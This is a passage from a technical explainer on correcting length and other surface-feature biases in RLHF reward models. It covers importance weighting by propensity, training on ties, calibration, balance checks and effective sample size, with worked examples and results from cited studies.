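The two terms in the numerator are the two channels that Moya and colleagues identify. The first, mean bias, arises when chosen responses are longer on average. The second, correlation leakage, arises when length and quality are correlated, so some of the weight meant for quality goes to length.

Importance weights remove only the first channel. They make the longer response win half the time at every difference in length, which sets μs to zero, but longer responses can still be better on average. Suppose that after weighting, Σcc = Σss = 1, Σsc = 0.5, μc = 0.1 and μs = 0, with β = 1. The weight on quality is then 2 × 0.1 / 0.75 = 0.267, and the weight on length is −2 × 0.05 / 0.75 = −0.133. The model subtracts half as much reward for each extra unit of length as it adds for each extra unit of quality, as in world B.

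### When the two channels cancel

Moya and colleagues conclude from this formula that a model will "generically" put some weight on a spurious feature if either μs or Σsc differs from zero. "Generically" here means for all possible values of the averages except a set of measure zero, where the two terms cancel exactly. The researchers add that more data of the same kind will not help.

World B is one of those exceptions. Suppose raters follow the Bradley–Terry model on quality alone, and the reward model can observe quality. A reward model that weights quality as the raters do and gives length no weight then predicts their choice probabilities exactly, so no other model can have a lower expected log loss. If quality and length are not perfectly correlated, these are the only optimal weights. Training on unlimited unweighted pairs therefore gives length no weight, however strongly length correlates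 with the label.

The linear formula gives the same result. If raters' log-odds are k times the difference in quality, then for small margins μc = k · Σcc / 2 and μs = k · Σsc / 2, so the numerator is zero. The numbers in world B also cancel exactly. With each difference counted as +1 or −1, μs is 0.26, Σsc is 0.52 and μc is 0.5, and 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26.

By the same reasoning, the averages before weighting in the example that gave −0.133 were μc = 0.133 and μs = 0.067. For these averages, the formula gives a weight of 0.267 on quality and zero on length. Weighting the pairs therefore introduced the entire length penalty and left the weight on quality unchanged.

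Moya and colleagues mention exact cancellation in their proof but treat it as a coincidence. They note that their theory uses only the averages, so it does not require a Bradley–Terry model of raters. The theorem is correct if the averages can take any values. But raters who judge visible quality in the Bradley–Terry way can produce only some averages, so the theorem does not show that accurate labels lead to length bias with unlimited data. If raters judge quality by some other rule, the cancellation may be only approximate.

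Moya and colleagues' simulations are mixed on this point. In one, labels depended only on core features that the model could see. The weight on the spurious features rose above the predicted value, then drifted down, but was still too high after 15,000 steps. They attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation. One would also expect this path if the optimum were zero and training had not yet reached it.

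Another simulation seems to contradict the derivation. When the spurious correlation was reversed at test time, accuracy levelled off just below chance, even with 50,000 training pairs. According to the settings listed for this run, the labels depend only on core features, but according to the general description of the linear experiments, they depend on the full feature difference, including the spurious part. If the general description applies, the raters were biased as in world A, and a lasting weight on the spurious feature is expected.

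### When quality is hard to observe or slow to learn

If raters judge quality, the case for weighting depends on the reward model having difficulty learning quality. The model may, for example, observe quality poorly. Length then carries information about quality that the model cannot get elsewhere, so unweighted training gives length a positive weight. The table extends the linear example by adding noise to the quality that the model observes, with the noise variance stated relative to a mean squared quality difference of 1.

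| Variance of the noise | Weight on length, unweighted training | Weight on length, weighted training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.133 |
| 0.75 | 0.067 | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.107 | −0.027 |

Weighting the preference pairs lowers the model's weight on length by 0.133 in every row, so it overcorrects whenever the model has any information about quality. Once the variance passes 0.75, however, the weighted model's weight on length is closer to zero than the unweighted model's.

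Whether a reward model should give length zero weight depends on how the developer will use the model. If it only ranks responses like those in its training data, a positive weight is useful, because longer responses in that data are better on average. Reinforcement learning breaks this correlation, since a language model can make its responses longer without making them better, as in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT experiment.

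A neural-network experiment by Moya and colleagues shows what can happen when quality is poorly observed. Each core feature equalled a hidden quality score plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, while a shortcut feature tracked six times that score with noise of 0.15, making it a far more precise guide to quality. When the team reversed the spurious correlations at test time, accuracy stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. More data could not help because relying on the shortcut was the best way to predict the training labels.

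The other possibility is that the model learns quality more slowly than length. At the start of training, each weight grows in proportion to its feature's mean difference, so length gains weight if chosen responses are longer on average. In the noise-free linear example, gradient descent from zero raises the weight on length to 0.051 before lowering it. At that peak, the weight on quality is only 0.164, compared with its final value of 0.267. A developer who stopped training there would have a length-biased model even though the raters were unbiased.

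Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, measured how much such correlations hurt reward models when data is limited. They used UltraFeedback responses rated for truthfulness and instruction following, and generated preference labels from a reward that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction following a weight of three quarters. They then varied the correlation between the two ratings in the training set, and tested each model on new pairs with the same correlation and on pairs with a negative correlation.

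| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation barely affected accuracy on familiar data but lowered it by almost seven points on pairs that broke the pattern. Across all of UltraFeedback, the two ratings have a correlation of 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the drop in accuracy as a statistical problem that unlimited data could in principle solve. This fits the cancellation argument better than a permanent bias would.

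### Why both labels at every length are not enough

Importance weights require overlap only in the label. To separate the effect of length from that of quality, a dataset must also contain long and short responses of the same quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar call the general condition latent positivity, which requires every combination of the features that matter to raters to occur. They note, for example, that completeness and conciseness rarely occur together, because a complete answer usually needs some elaboration.

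A small reward-learning experiment by Moya and colleagues has label overlap without latent positivity. Whenever two responses in a training pair differed in the spurious feature, they differed by the same amount in one core feature. The true reward weights were 0.1 on the core feature and zero on the spurious one, so the response with more of both won about 52.5% of the time. Both labels occurred, but the data did not determine how to divide the 0.1 between the two features. Gradient descent from zero would give each of them 0.05. Importance weights that balanced the labels in these pairs would push the sum of the two reward weights to zero, erasing a real preference for quality.

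### Prompts and users that call for different lengths

The right length also depends on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar model this with a reward that peaks at a different level of conciseness for each task, higher for summaries than for creative writing. A single propensity averages over these differences. Similarly, the right answer to a harmful request is often a short refusal, and in practice weighting has wrongly suppressed pairs in which such a refusal is the better response.

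Users also differ, and they often judge responses to prompts they wrote themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like detailed answers more than other people do. Expertise then affects both the responses in a pair and the choice between them, which makes it a confounder. A reward model trained on the pooled data may wrongly learn to favor jargon for all users.

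One experiment tested how serious confounding can be using an augmented version of HH-RLHF, a dataset with one set of prompts judged for helpfulness and another judged for harmlessness. The augmented version has labels for both objectives on both sets, which made it possible to control how often a rater's objective matched the type of prompt. The reward models also received each rater's objective as input. When the match was perfect in training, all three model designs scored below 55% on pairs where objective and prompt type did not match. Accuracy rose as mismatched pairs became more common in training. Giving a reward model the rater's objective therefore does not help much if raters with each objective see only one kind of prompt.

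In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that adjusts the role of length to the prompt. It has one output for quality, one for length, and a third that uses the prompt to set the weight of the length score. Training penalizes correlation between the quality score and length. They compared this model on WebGPT with ordinary training and with training on a balanced dataset, in which length differences were symmetric within bins of 10 tokens. Balancing the dataset has essentially the same aim as importance weighting, so the results for the balanced dataset are also relevant to weighting.

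| Training method | Accuracy | Correlation of reward with length | Mean response length after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 261 |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 125 |
| Adaptive length | 63.2% | −0.02 | 228 |

Before reinforcement learning, the language model's responses averaged 198 tokens. Training on balanced data made them much shorter, as one would expect in world B, where removing the correlation creates a penalty on length. GPT-4o, as judge, also preferred the responses from ordinary training to those from balanced data, by 45% to 25% with the rest tied. It preferred the adaptive model's responses to those from ordinary training by 37% to 28%.

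The evidence for world B is weaker than it looks in the table. The negative correlation was found with Vicuna-7B, but the correlation with balanced data was +0.12 for Llama 3 8B and −0.04 for Vicuna-13B. With both of these models, the adaptive method was also slightly less accurate than ordinary training. A drop in accuracy from balancing does not distinguish the worlds either, because in world A the test labels would contain the same bias.

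Bu and colleagues also report results for "length-neutral" pairs, in which the chosen response is shorter, and "length-sensitive" pairs, which are all other pairs. These groups are close to the opposed and aligned pairs, respectively, and do not identify prompts for which a long answer is appropriate. Any method that reduces the preference for length will tend to do better on opposed pairs and worse on aligned ones.

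A developer who weights pairs can also estimate π(d) separately for each type of prompt, but this alone still removes every preference for length, including legitimate ones. The developer also has to decide how often the longer response should win. If that share is τ(d) for a given type of prompt, the weight becomes τ(d)/π(d), and the best margin rises by logit τ(d) compared with a target that ignores length. Setting τ = ½ removes the whole effect of length, and setting τ = π leaves the pairs as they are. One might choose ½ for factual questions and π for requests for a detailed tutorial.

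The preference labels cannot be used to determine τ, because they do not separate bias from legitimate preference. The adaptive method has the same limitation, since it learns the role of length for each prompt from those labels. If raters were biased towards length only on certain prompts, it would learn to reward length on those prompts.

### Weights that use a measure of quality

A separate measure of quality can show how much of the preference for length is legitimate. Let z be the measured difference in quality between the two responses. The target distribution can then require that length make no difference among pairs with the same z, which gives the weight

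w = P(label | z) / P(label | d, z).

In world B, length does not help predict the label once quality is known, so every weight is 1 and training is unchanged. In world A, the weights range from 0.68 to 1.92. The best margin for the longer response becomes 0.985 when it is better and −0.985 when it is worse, so the length bias disappears. These margins are slightly smaller in magnitude than the 1.099 that quality alone would give, again because averaging shrinks log-odds. This target matches Fein and colleagues' definition of length bias.

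The method depends on an accurate measure of quality. Unit tests and known solutions work for code and mathematics, but open-ended answers often require a language model's score, which may favour length. A noisy measure also captures only part of the link between length and quality, and the weights would remove the rest as if it were bias. The method also needs enough aligned and opposed pairs at each level of quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar argue that developers should collect such data deliberately, by varying one property of the responses at a time, and could ask users to explain their choices.

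### Training on ties

Ties provide information about quality without requiring a score for every response. Moya and colleagues propose adding pairs of responses that are equally good but differ in their spurious features, and choosing each winner at random, without changing the loss function. If the model prefers one of two tied responses by a margin of 2, a label that agrees pushes the margin up with a gradient of size 0.119, and a label that disagrees pushes it down with a gradient of size 0.881. On average, this moves the margin towards zero until the model scores both responses equally.

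In the linear model, ties increase Σss without adding to μs or Σsc. Under certain conditions, they shrink the spurious weight at least to a fraction

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

of its original size, where α is the share of ordinary pairs, and λ and σ² are the mean squared spurious differences in ordinary pairs and in ties. With 30% ties and σ² five times λ, the fraction is 0.32. The table applies this to linear versions of the two worlds, which have the same mean difference in length.

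| Weight on length | Ordinary training | Importance weights | Ordinary training with 30% ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| World A: biased raters | 0.133 | 0 | 0.042 |
| World B: raters judge quality | 0 | −0.133 | 0 |

Importance weights subtract the same amount in both worlds, so the developer needs to know which world applies. Ties shrink a bias if there is one and otherwise change nothing. They remove less of the bias than weights do in world A, but they cannot create a penalty as large as that bias in world B. Ties also act on any spurious feature that differs between the tied responses, whereas weights correct only for features that someone has measured.

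Moya and colleagues tested ties on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with made-up hotel recommendations. The correct choice depended on price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other attributes, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, correlated at 0.99 with the hotel's true value during training.

| Training data | Same correlation | No correlation | Reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
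| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With 30% ties, small spurious contrast | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| With 30% ties, large spurious contrast | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |

The labels depended only on true value, but the model still relied on the other attributes. This is further evidence that ordinary training can produce a biased model even when the labels are accurate. In a separate series of runs, making ties only 10% of the data raised accuracy under the reversed correlation by 11.4 points, about half the gain from making them 50%. However, a correlation of 0.99 is much stronger than the link between length and quality in real preference data, and the team has not tested the method on natural preferences.

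Some ties are much more useful than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) starts from a model trained on ordinary pairs and keeps the ties that this model gives the largest reward margins, positive or negative. A large margin on a tie means that the model is relying on something other than quality. Under the paper's assumptions, the expected benefit of a tie with margin m is proportional to m · tanh(m/2), so a tie with a margin of 2 has about 76 times the expected benefit of one with a margin of 0.2.

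Moya and colleagues made ties by changing only the spurious features of the chosen response. For hotels, they replaced the seven irrelevant attributes with those of another hotel. In a second task, they inserted emojis into answers from a safety dataset, then made ties by deleting them from the safe answer. Under the reversed correlation, accuracy with 500 ties chosen by margin was 92.1% for hotels and 68.4% for emojis, compared with 74.6% and 59.3% with 500 chosen at random. They assume that a pool of reliable ties exists, and note that building one for natural preference data remains an open problem.

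Asking raters to mark ties would not help if the raters are biased toward length. A rater who favors longer responses would judge two responses equal when the shorter one is better by just enough to offset the other's length. Training on such ties would teach the reward model to make the same trade-off. Rewriting a response at a different length while preserving its content avoids this, but only if someone who is not swayed by length can confirm that the two versions are equally good.

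## Estimating the weights from data

The weight 1/(2π(d)) requires a propensity for every pair, which a developer has to estimate from the preference data. The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose the surface features to correct for.
2. Measure them in both responses and take the differences, d.
3. Fit a model of the propensity, π(d).
4. Give each pair the weight 1/(2π(d)), with d as chosen minus rejected.
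5. Divide every weight by the average weight. Otherwise, errors in the propensities could change the overall size of the training steps.
6. Check that the features no longer predict the label in the weighted data.
7. Train the reward model on the weighted loss.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Selection Bias Explorations and Debias Methods for Natural Language Sentence Matching Datasets*, applied nearly the same procedure to pairs of Quora questions labelled by whether they mean the same thing. Their features were how often each question appears in the dataset and how many other questions the dataset pairs with both. These counts have nothing to do with meaning, yet a classifier that saw nothing else reached 79.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.6% for a neural network that read the questions. They weighted the validation and test pairs as well as the training pairs.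 Developers of reward models have a reason to do the same, because the version that relies most on length can look best on unweighted validation data.

### Measuring the features

Most surface features are easy to count. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length in characters, paragraphs by line breaks, bold type by double asterisks, and enthusiasm by exclamation marks. It also treats word overlap with the prompt as a possible bias. Overlap needs more care because a response with high overlap may simply be on topic, and weighting would then remove a preference for relevance.

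An extra 100 words changes a 50-word response much more than a 1,000-word one. Taking the logarithm of each length before subtracting makes d depend on the ratio of the two lengths.

### Bins, regression and flexible classifiers

The simplest way to estimate π(d) is to count aligned and opposed pairs in bins, as in the earlier example with small and large gaps. This assumes nothing about the shape of π(d), but estimates from small bins are noisy. If a bin holds nine aligned pairs and one opposed pair, the estimated propensity is 0.9 and the opposed pair gets a weight of 5. One more opposed pair would reduce that weight to 2.75.

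*Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) addresses the same problem in recommender systems by averaging each estimated propensity with an overall rate. Averaging the estimate of 0.9 equally with an overall rate of 0.63 gives 0.765, which lowers the weight of the opposed pair from 5 to 2.13. This smoothing helps if the bin's estimate was extreme by chance, but it leaves some bias if length really matters that much in this range. Clipping, which caps the weights, involves a similar trade-off.

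Logistic regression uses all the pairs to fit one coefficient:

logit π(d) = k · d.

The formula has no intercept, so π(0) = ½ and π(−d) = 1 − π(d), and swapping the two responses flips the prediction, as it should. An intercept can make the weights useless. If every pair enters as chosen minus rejected, every label is the same, and the regression can fit them all by making the intercept huge. Every propensity is then close to 1, and every pair gets nearly the same weight.

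This regression is a Bradley–Terry model whose only input is length. Prompt type cannot be a separate term, because both responses answer the same prompt, but each type can have its own k.

The regression's weakness is that it assumes the log-odds of the longer response winning rise linearly with the length gap. Suppose length gaps of 50 and 300 words are equally common, and the longer response wins 60% of the time at 50 words and 65% at 300. The best-fitting k is then 0.224 per 100 words.

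| Gap in length | Longer response wins | Fitted propensity | Longer response wins after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 words | 60% | 52.8% | 57.3% |
| 300 words | 65% | 66.2% | 48.7% |

The large gap dominates the fit, so the weights barely correct the small gap. A reward model trained on these pairs could still learn to give slightly padded responses higher scores.

A flexible classifier, such as a small neural network or a set of decision trees, can fit a curved relationship. Its predictions will not automatically satisfy the symmetry, but a developer can enforce it by running the classifier on both orders of a pair and averaging its prediction for the first order with one minus its prediction for the second.

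### Evidence that length bias is not linear

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured how a trained reward model's rewards vary with response length. They trained an ordinary reward model on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, then trained a small network to predict its rewards from length alone. The fitted reward rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly.

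The method, FiMi-RM, then penalises any correlation between the reward and this curve, updating the curve as the reward model changes. The table compares its accuracy on held-out pairs with that of ordinary training and two methods that assume a linear relationship: a fixed penalty per unit of length, and ODIN, which trains separate outputs for length and quality.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B, aligned pairs | Qwen2.5-7B, opposed pairs | Gemma2-9B, aligned pairs | Gemma2-9B, opposed pairs |
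|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM narrowed the gap between aligned and opposed pairs far more than the linear methods did, and its overall accuracy was within one point of ordinary training. In best-of-8 sampling with the Qwen model, it also raised the length-adjusted win rate from 68.3% to 72.6%. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve, because a stronger linear penalty would also have narrowed the gap. The curve is better evidence, but it describes the model's rewards rather than the labels, and part of its rise may reflect the real value of a fuller answer.

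If the labels follow a similar curve, π depends on more than the difference in length. Going from 50 to 100 tokens would matter more than going from 350 to 400. A developer can allow for this by fitting

logit π = f(length of response 1) − f(length of response 2),

where f is any smooth curve. Swapping the responses still flips the prediction. This form also avoids the problem of margins that do not add up, because the correction is a fixed amount for each response, which a scalar reward can represent.

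### Estimating the weight without a propensity

The weight is a ratio of two distributions, and a classifier can estimate such a ratio directly. In *Permutation Weighting*, Arbour, Dimmery and Sondhi (2019) do this for medical and economic data. They copy the dataset and shuffle the treatments in the copy, so that treatment no longer depends on a person's characteristics. They then train a classifier to distinguish shuffled records from real ones. The weight of a real record is the classifier's odds that it is shuffled.

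For preference pairs, shuffling means choosing the winner of each pair at random. In the earlier example, 300 of the pairs with a large length gap were aligned and 100 were opposed. Shuffling would give about 200 of each. The odds that an opposed pair with a large gap came from the shuffled data rather than the original are therefore 200 to 100, which gives it a weight of 2, as before. Each pair has only two possible labels, so including it once with each label removes the randomness of the shuffle.

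The main advantage is that the classifier's error is related to the remaining imbalance. Arbour and colleagues prove that a smaller error gives tighter bounds on bias and variance, so a developer can choose between classifiers by their error on held-out data. The method also works when the treatment is a number, so it would suit datasets where annotators rate how strongly they prefer a response.

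Balancing methods solve for weights that satisfy specified conditions. If the label is independent of d, the weighted values of chosen minus rejected are symmetric around zero, so the weighted averages of d, d³ and the sign of d must all be zero. Entropy balancing, for example, finds the most even weights that meet such conditions. With only the sign of d as a condition, 630 aligned pairs and 370 opposed ones again give a weight ratio of 1.70. Schuster and colleagues used a similar principle to search for weights on phrases in FEVER.

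A propensity model with the wrong functional form can leave any amount of imbalance. Balancing methods guarantee balance on the listed conditions when a solution exists, but not on any others. For example, even if d averages zero, there can still be a preference in one direction when the gap is small and in the opposite direction when it is large. Arbour and colleagues show that several balancing methods are special cases of their classifier, each with its own loss and set of input features.

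Some weights are not derived from a balance condition. As a comparison for their main method in *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues built length-only weights by lowering or raising each pair's weight according to its standardised difference in word count. They left the weight at 1 for pairs whose standardised difference was greater than 1 in either direction, because the formula would have adjusted those weights by very large amounts. This method does not ensure that length is independent of the label, so its results provide little evidence about fitted propensities.

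### Several features at once

Long responses tend to have more lists and bold type, so estimating a separate weight for each feature and multiplying the weights corrects for the same preference more than once. Suppose that in each of 1,000 pairs, one response is longer and one has more lists, and that the chosen response is the longer one in 63% of pairs and the one with more lists in 63%.

| | Chosen has more lists | Chosen has fewer lists |
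|---|---|---|
| **Chosen is longer** | 530 pairs; joint weight 0.755; product 0.630 | 100 pairs; joint weight 1.000; product 1.073 |
| **Chosen is shorter** | 100 pairs; joint weight 1.000; product 1.073 | 270 pairs; joint weight 1.481; product 1.826 |

The joint weight compares each cell with its mirror image, where both differences have the opposite sign, and brings both features to exactly 50%. With the product, the longer response wins only 42.4% of the weighted pairs, so the reward model would learn to penalise length.

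A single regression on the differences in length and lists avoids the error. Fitted separately, length and lists each get a coefficient of 0.532, for a total of 1.064 when one response has more of both. Fitted together, they get 0.337 each, for a total of 0.674, which matches the log of the odds, 530 to 270.

The Quora features overlap even more. In Zhang, Bai and colleagues' tests, the number of shared partner questions alone predicted the label with 79.7% accuracy, and all three features together did no better. Bins also become impractical as features are added. Six features that can each be higher, equal or lower give 729 bins, many of them nearly empty, so a regression or classifier has to pool information across them.

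### Features that need their own classifier

A simple count can't measure warmth or flattery, so a developer needs a classifier to score them, and its mistakes affect the weights. Suppose the warmer response wins 63% of pairs, but the classifier picks the wrong response as the warmer one 20% of the time, at random. The response it picks then wins only 57.8% of pairs, so the weights are too close to equal, and a fifth of pairs get the weight meant for the opposite outcome. After weighting, the truly warmer response still wins 58.5% of the time, which leaves about two thirds of the imbalance.

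A balance check that used the same classifier would not reveal this, because the response the classifier picks would win exactly 50% of the weighted pairs. To detect the problem, the developer needs a sample of pairs whose tone people have judged. Errors related to quality are worse, because if the classifier tends to rate clear answers as warm, the weights will partly remove the preference for clarity.

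### What the propensity model may see

Giving the propensity model the full text of both responses would improve its predictions but make the weights useless, because the model could then predict the label from quality. In the extreme case, it would learn s, the share of annotators who prefer response 1. The best margin would then be logit s − logit s = 0, so the reward model would have nothing left to learn.

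The input must therefore contain the surface features and as little else as possible. Puli and colleagues applied this rule to classifying birds photographed against land or water. They estimated the weights from a narrow border around each picture, which mostly shows background. In the test set, they reversed the link between bird and background. Test accuracy was 66% with ordinary training and 83% with their full method, which combines the weights with a further constraint on the model.

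*Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) instead gives the weight model a corrupted version of the whole input, intended to destroy its meaning and leave the nuisance. For text, a developer might shuffle the words, which preserves length and punctuation but also much of the content. In the Schrödinger's cat example, the shuffled text would still contain "superposition" or "entanglement", which is enough to tell the right answer from the wrong one. Giving the weight model a short list of measured differences is safer, but it would miss any bias that nobody thought to measure.

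### Cross-fitting and calibration

A flexible propensity model can memorise the labels of its own training pairs. It then gives each observed label a probability near 1, so every weight is close to ½, or close to 1 after normalisation, and the pairs are almost unweighted. Cross-fitting prevents this by splitting the pairs into, say, five parts and predicting the labels in each part with a model fitted on the other four. Puli and colleagues and the Quora team both used cross-fitting. It matters much less for a regression with one coefficient, which has little capacity to memorise.

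The probabilities must also be calibrated, meaning that among pairs with a predicted propensity of 0.63, the predicted outcome occurs 63% of the time. Ranking the pairs accurately is not enough, because the weight depends on the probability itself. If the model outputs 0.80 where the true figure is 0.63, an opposed pair weighs four times as much as an aligned one instead of 1.70 times. This reverses the bias, and the longer response wins only 29.9% of the weighted pairs.

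Xiong and colleagues prove that once the calibration error passes a threshold, debiasing gets worse as the error grows. The threshold is lower when the legitimate evidence leaves the label uncertain, as it often does when annotators disagree. They also find that the bias-only models commonly used for two language tasks are poorly calibrated.

One of their remedies, temperature scaling, divides the model's log-odds by a constant. A constant of 2.6 would turn the overconfident 0.80 back into 0.63. This also keeps the symmetry between the two responses. Their other remedy, Dirichlet calibration, is more flexible but includes an intercept, which a developer would have to constrain.

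### Checking the balance

The first check is to pick the longer response in every weighted pair. This rule should be right 50% of the time, apart from sampling noise, both overall and within every range of length differences. Errors of opposite sign can cancel in the overall figure, as they did with the cruder weights in the earlier example. The same test applies to every other feature and, if the propensities vary by prompt type, within each type.

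Combinations of features need a second check. A new classifier, trained on the weighted differences, should do no better than chance on weighted pairs it has not seen, with a log loss near 0.693. This classifier should be more flexible than the propensity model, or it may miss the same patterns. In the example with gaps of 50 and 300 words, a second linear regression would give a coefficient of almost zero, although the longer response still wins 57.3% of pairs with the small gap.

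A correlation of zero also does not rule out non-linear dependence. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, criticise earlier debiasing methods for this reason and instead penalise mutual information, which captures such dependence. Their method trains a small network to predict how two responses differ in a feature from the reward model's internal representations of them, and trains the reward model to make that prediction fail. A developer could use a similar network after training to look for length information that the weights did not remove.

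Passing these checks does not show that the preference for length was a bias in the first place.

### Propensities in reward models trained on user feedback

Some reward models learn from what users do, such as copying a response, instead of from labelled pairs. In this setting, propensity usually means the chance that feedback appears at all, as in Joachims and colleagues' work on search clicks. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, note that users often copy a good factual answer but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they like it. The lack of a copy is therefore stronger evidence of a poor response when the response is a factual answer.

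Their method, ImplicitRM, trains two small networks on the output of a frozen language model. One estimates p, the probability that the user liked the response, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user would act on it. The user copies a response only if both hold, so an uncopied response was liked with probability

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

If p is 0.7, the chance that an uncopied response was liked is 65% in casual chat with t = 0.2, but 32% for a factual question with t = 0.8. Training counts the response as partly liked and partly disliked in those proportions, updates both networks, and repeats.

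The team simulated user feedback from three datasets with explicit ratings. On HelpSteer, ImplicitRM explained 31% of the variance in the true labels, compared with 12% for a model that treated every uncopied response as disliked. Plain inverse-propensity weighting explained only 6%, though it did slightly better than no correction on the other two datasets. Freezing the propensity network reduced ImplicitRM's 31% to 22%.

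These gains rest on an assumption that cannot be checked from the feedback. The copy rate depends only on the product of p and t, so p = 0.7 with t = 0.2 predicts the same 14% rate as p = 0.2 with t = 0.7. Both networks see the full response, and the likelihood does not prevent one from learning what the other should learn. The proof that the method is unbiased assumes that the estimated probabilities are correct. Real user logs would be a harder test than simulated ones.

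*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* uses a company's historical records. Its method, DeconfoundLM, subtracts the estimated effect of known confounders from the reward signal before fine-tuning, instead of using propensities. This is closer to the offset loss than to weighting. In simulations, DeconfoundLM recovered causal relationships more accurately.

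## Extreme weights and the loss of effective data

Importance weights correct the average loss but also make it noisier. If opposed pairs are rare at large differences in length, a few of them largely determine what the reward model learns there, so a different sample could have produced a different model.

### Why variance grows with the mean squared weight

The weighted average loss over N independent pairs has variance Var(w · loss) / N, which is at most E[w² · loss²] / N. If the loss never exceeds B, the variance is at most B² · E[w²] / N, a bound that *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (2018) proves. Doubling a pair's weight doubles its contribution to the average but quadruples its contribution to the variance.

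The survey statistician Leslie Kish turned this into a rule of thumb, the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw².

When the average weight is 1, Kish's effective sample size equals N / E[w²], the number of equally weighted pairs that would give about the same variance. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, point out that Kish's rule assumes a roughly constant variance and works best when the quantity being estimated is only weakly related to the variable that determines the weights.

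For preference pairs, the rule gives a simple formula. Take a bin of pairs with the same size of feature difference, and let π be the share of them that are aligned. Aligned pairs weigh 1/(2π) and opposed pairs 1/(2(1 − π)), so

E[w²] = π / (4π²) + (1 − π) / (4(1 − π)²) = 1 / (4π(1 − π)).

The effective fraction of the bin is therefore 4π(1 − π).

| Aligned pairs | Weight of an opposed pair | Effective fraction |
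|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.25 | 96% |
| 63% | 1.35 | 93% |
| 80% | 2.5 | 64% |
| 95% | 10 | 19% |
| 98% | 25 | 8% |

Singhal and colleagues measured imbalances between 56% and 63%. Correcting them with weights that depend only on which response is longer reduces the effective amount of data by at most 7%.

### Fine bins and many features

Weighting loses more effective data when the weights depend on the size of the length gap. Suppose that the log-odds of the longer response winning are proportional to the gap, and that gaps follow an exponential distribution, with many small gaps and a long tail of large ones. If the log-odds are 0.6 at the average gap, the longer response wins 63% of all pairs, but the effective fraction of the data is 78%, compared with 93% for weights that ignore the gap's size. If the log-odds are 1 at the average gap, the longer response wins 69% of pairs and the mean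 squared weight is infinite.

Real labels may be less extreme. If annotators' preferences level off as responses get longer, as rewards did in the study by Zhao and colleagues, the largest weights from a linear regression are mostly extrapolation errors.

Narrow bins also produce large weights by chance, such as the weight of 5 in the earlier bin with nine aligned pairs and one opposed pair. If the true π is 0.6, the correct weight is 1.25, but about 4% of ten-pair bins will still have this split.

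Adding features has a similar effect. If independent features each add 0.532 to the log-odds, the figure for a 63% imbalance, the effective fraction falls from 93% with one feature to 61% with six and 41% with ten. With ten features, the largest weight is about 103, for a pair in which the rejected response has more of all ten. Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky (2016) note in *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* that a richer propensity model predicts better, which moves its probabilities towards 0 and 1.

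A developer therefore has a reason to weight only on features that the reward model would otherwise learn to reward. Little and Vartivarian show that, similarly, weighting a survey on a variable unrelated to the answers adds variance and removes no bias. Clivio, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Deconfounding Scores and Representation Learning for Causal Effect Estimation with Weak Overlap*, prove that replacing a set of features with a summary of them never increases the mean squared density ratio. But the summary has to keep whatever causes the bias, and a developer may not know in advance what that is.

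### An example with rare opposed pairs

For example, a dataset of 10,000 pairs might contain 9,000 with an ordinary gap in length and a π of 0.6, and 1,000 with a very large gap and a π of 0.98.

| Gap in length | Aligned pairs | Opposed pairs | Weight if aligned | Weight if opposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,400 | 3,600 | 0.833 | 1.25 |
| Very large | 980 | 20 | 0.510 | 25 |

The mean squared weight is 0.9 / 0.96 + 0.1 / 0.0784 = 2.21, so the effective sample size is about 4,520 pairs, or 45% of the data. The 20 opposed pairs with a very large gap make up 0.2% of the dataset and 5% of the total weight, but 56% of the sum of squared weights.

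Those 20 pairs may also be unusually unreliable. If annotators press the wrong button in 1% of comparisons, about ten of the 20 are mislabeled, and the weights make each of those errors count 25 times as much.

The figure of 45% describes neither part of the data well. The 9,000 ordinary pairs have an effective sample size of 8,640, while the 1,000 pairs with a very large gap have an effective sample size of only 78. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018) make the same criticism more generally in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*. The formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same result whatever quantity is being estimated, even though the same weighted sample can estimate one quantity well and another very badly.

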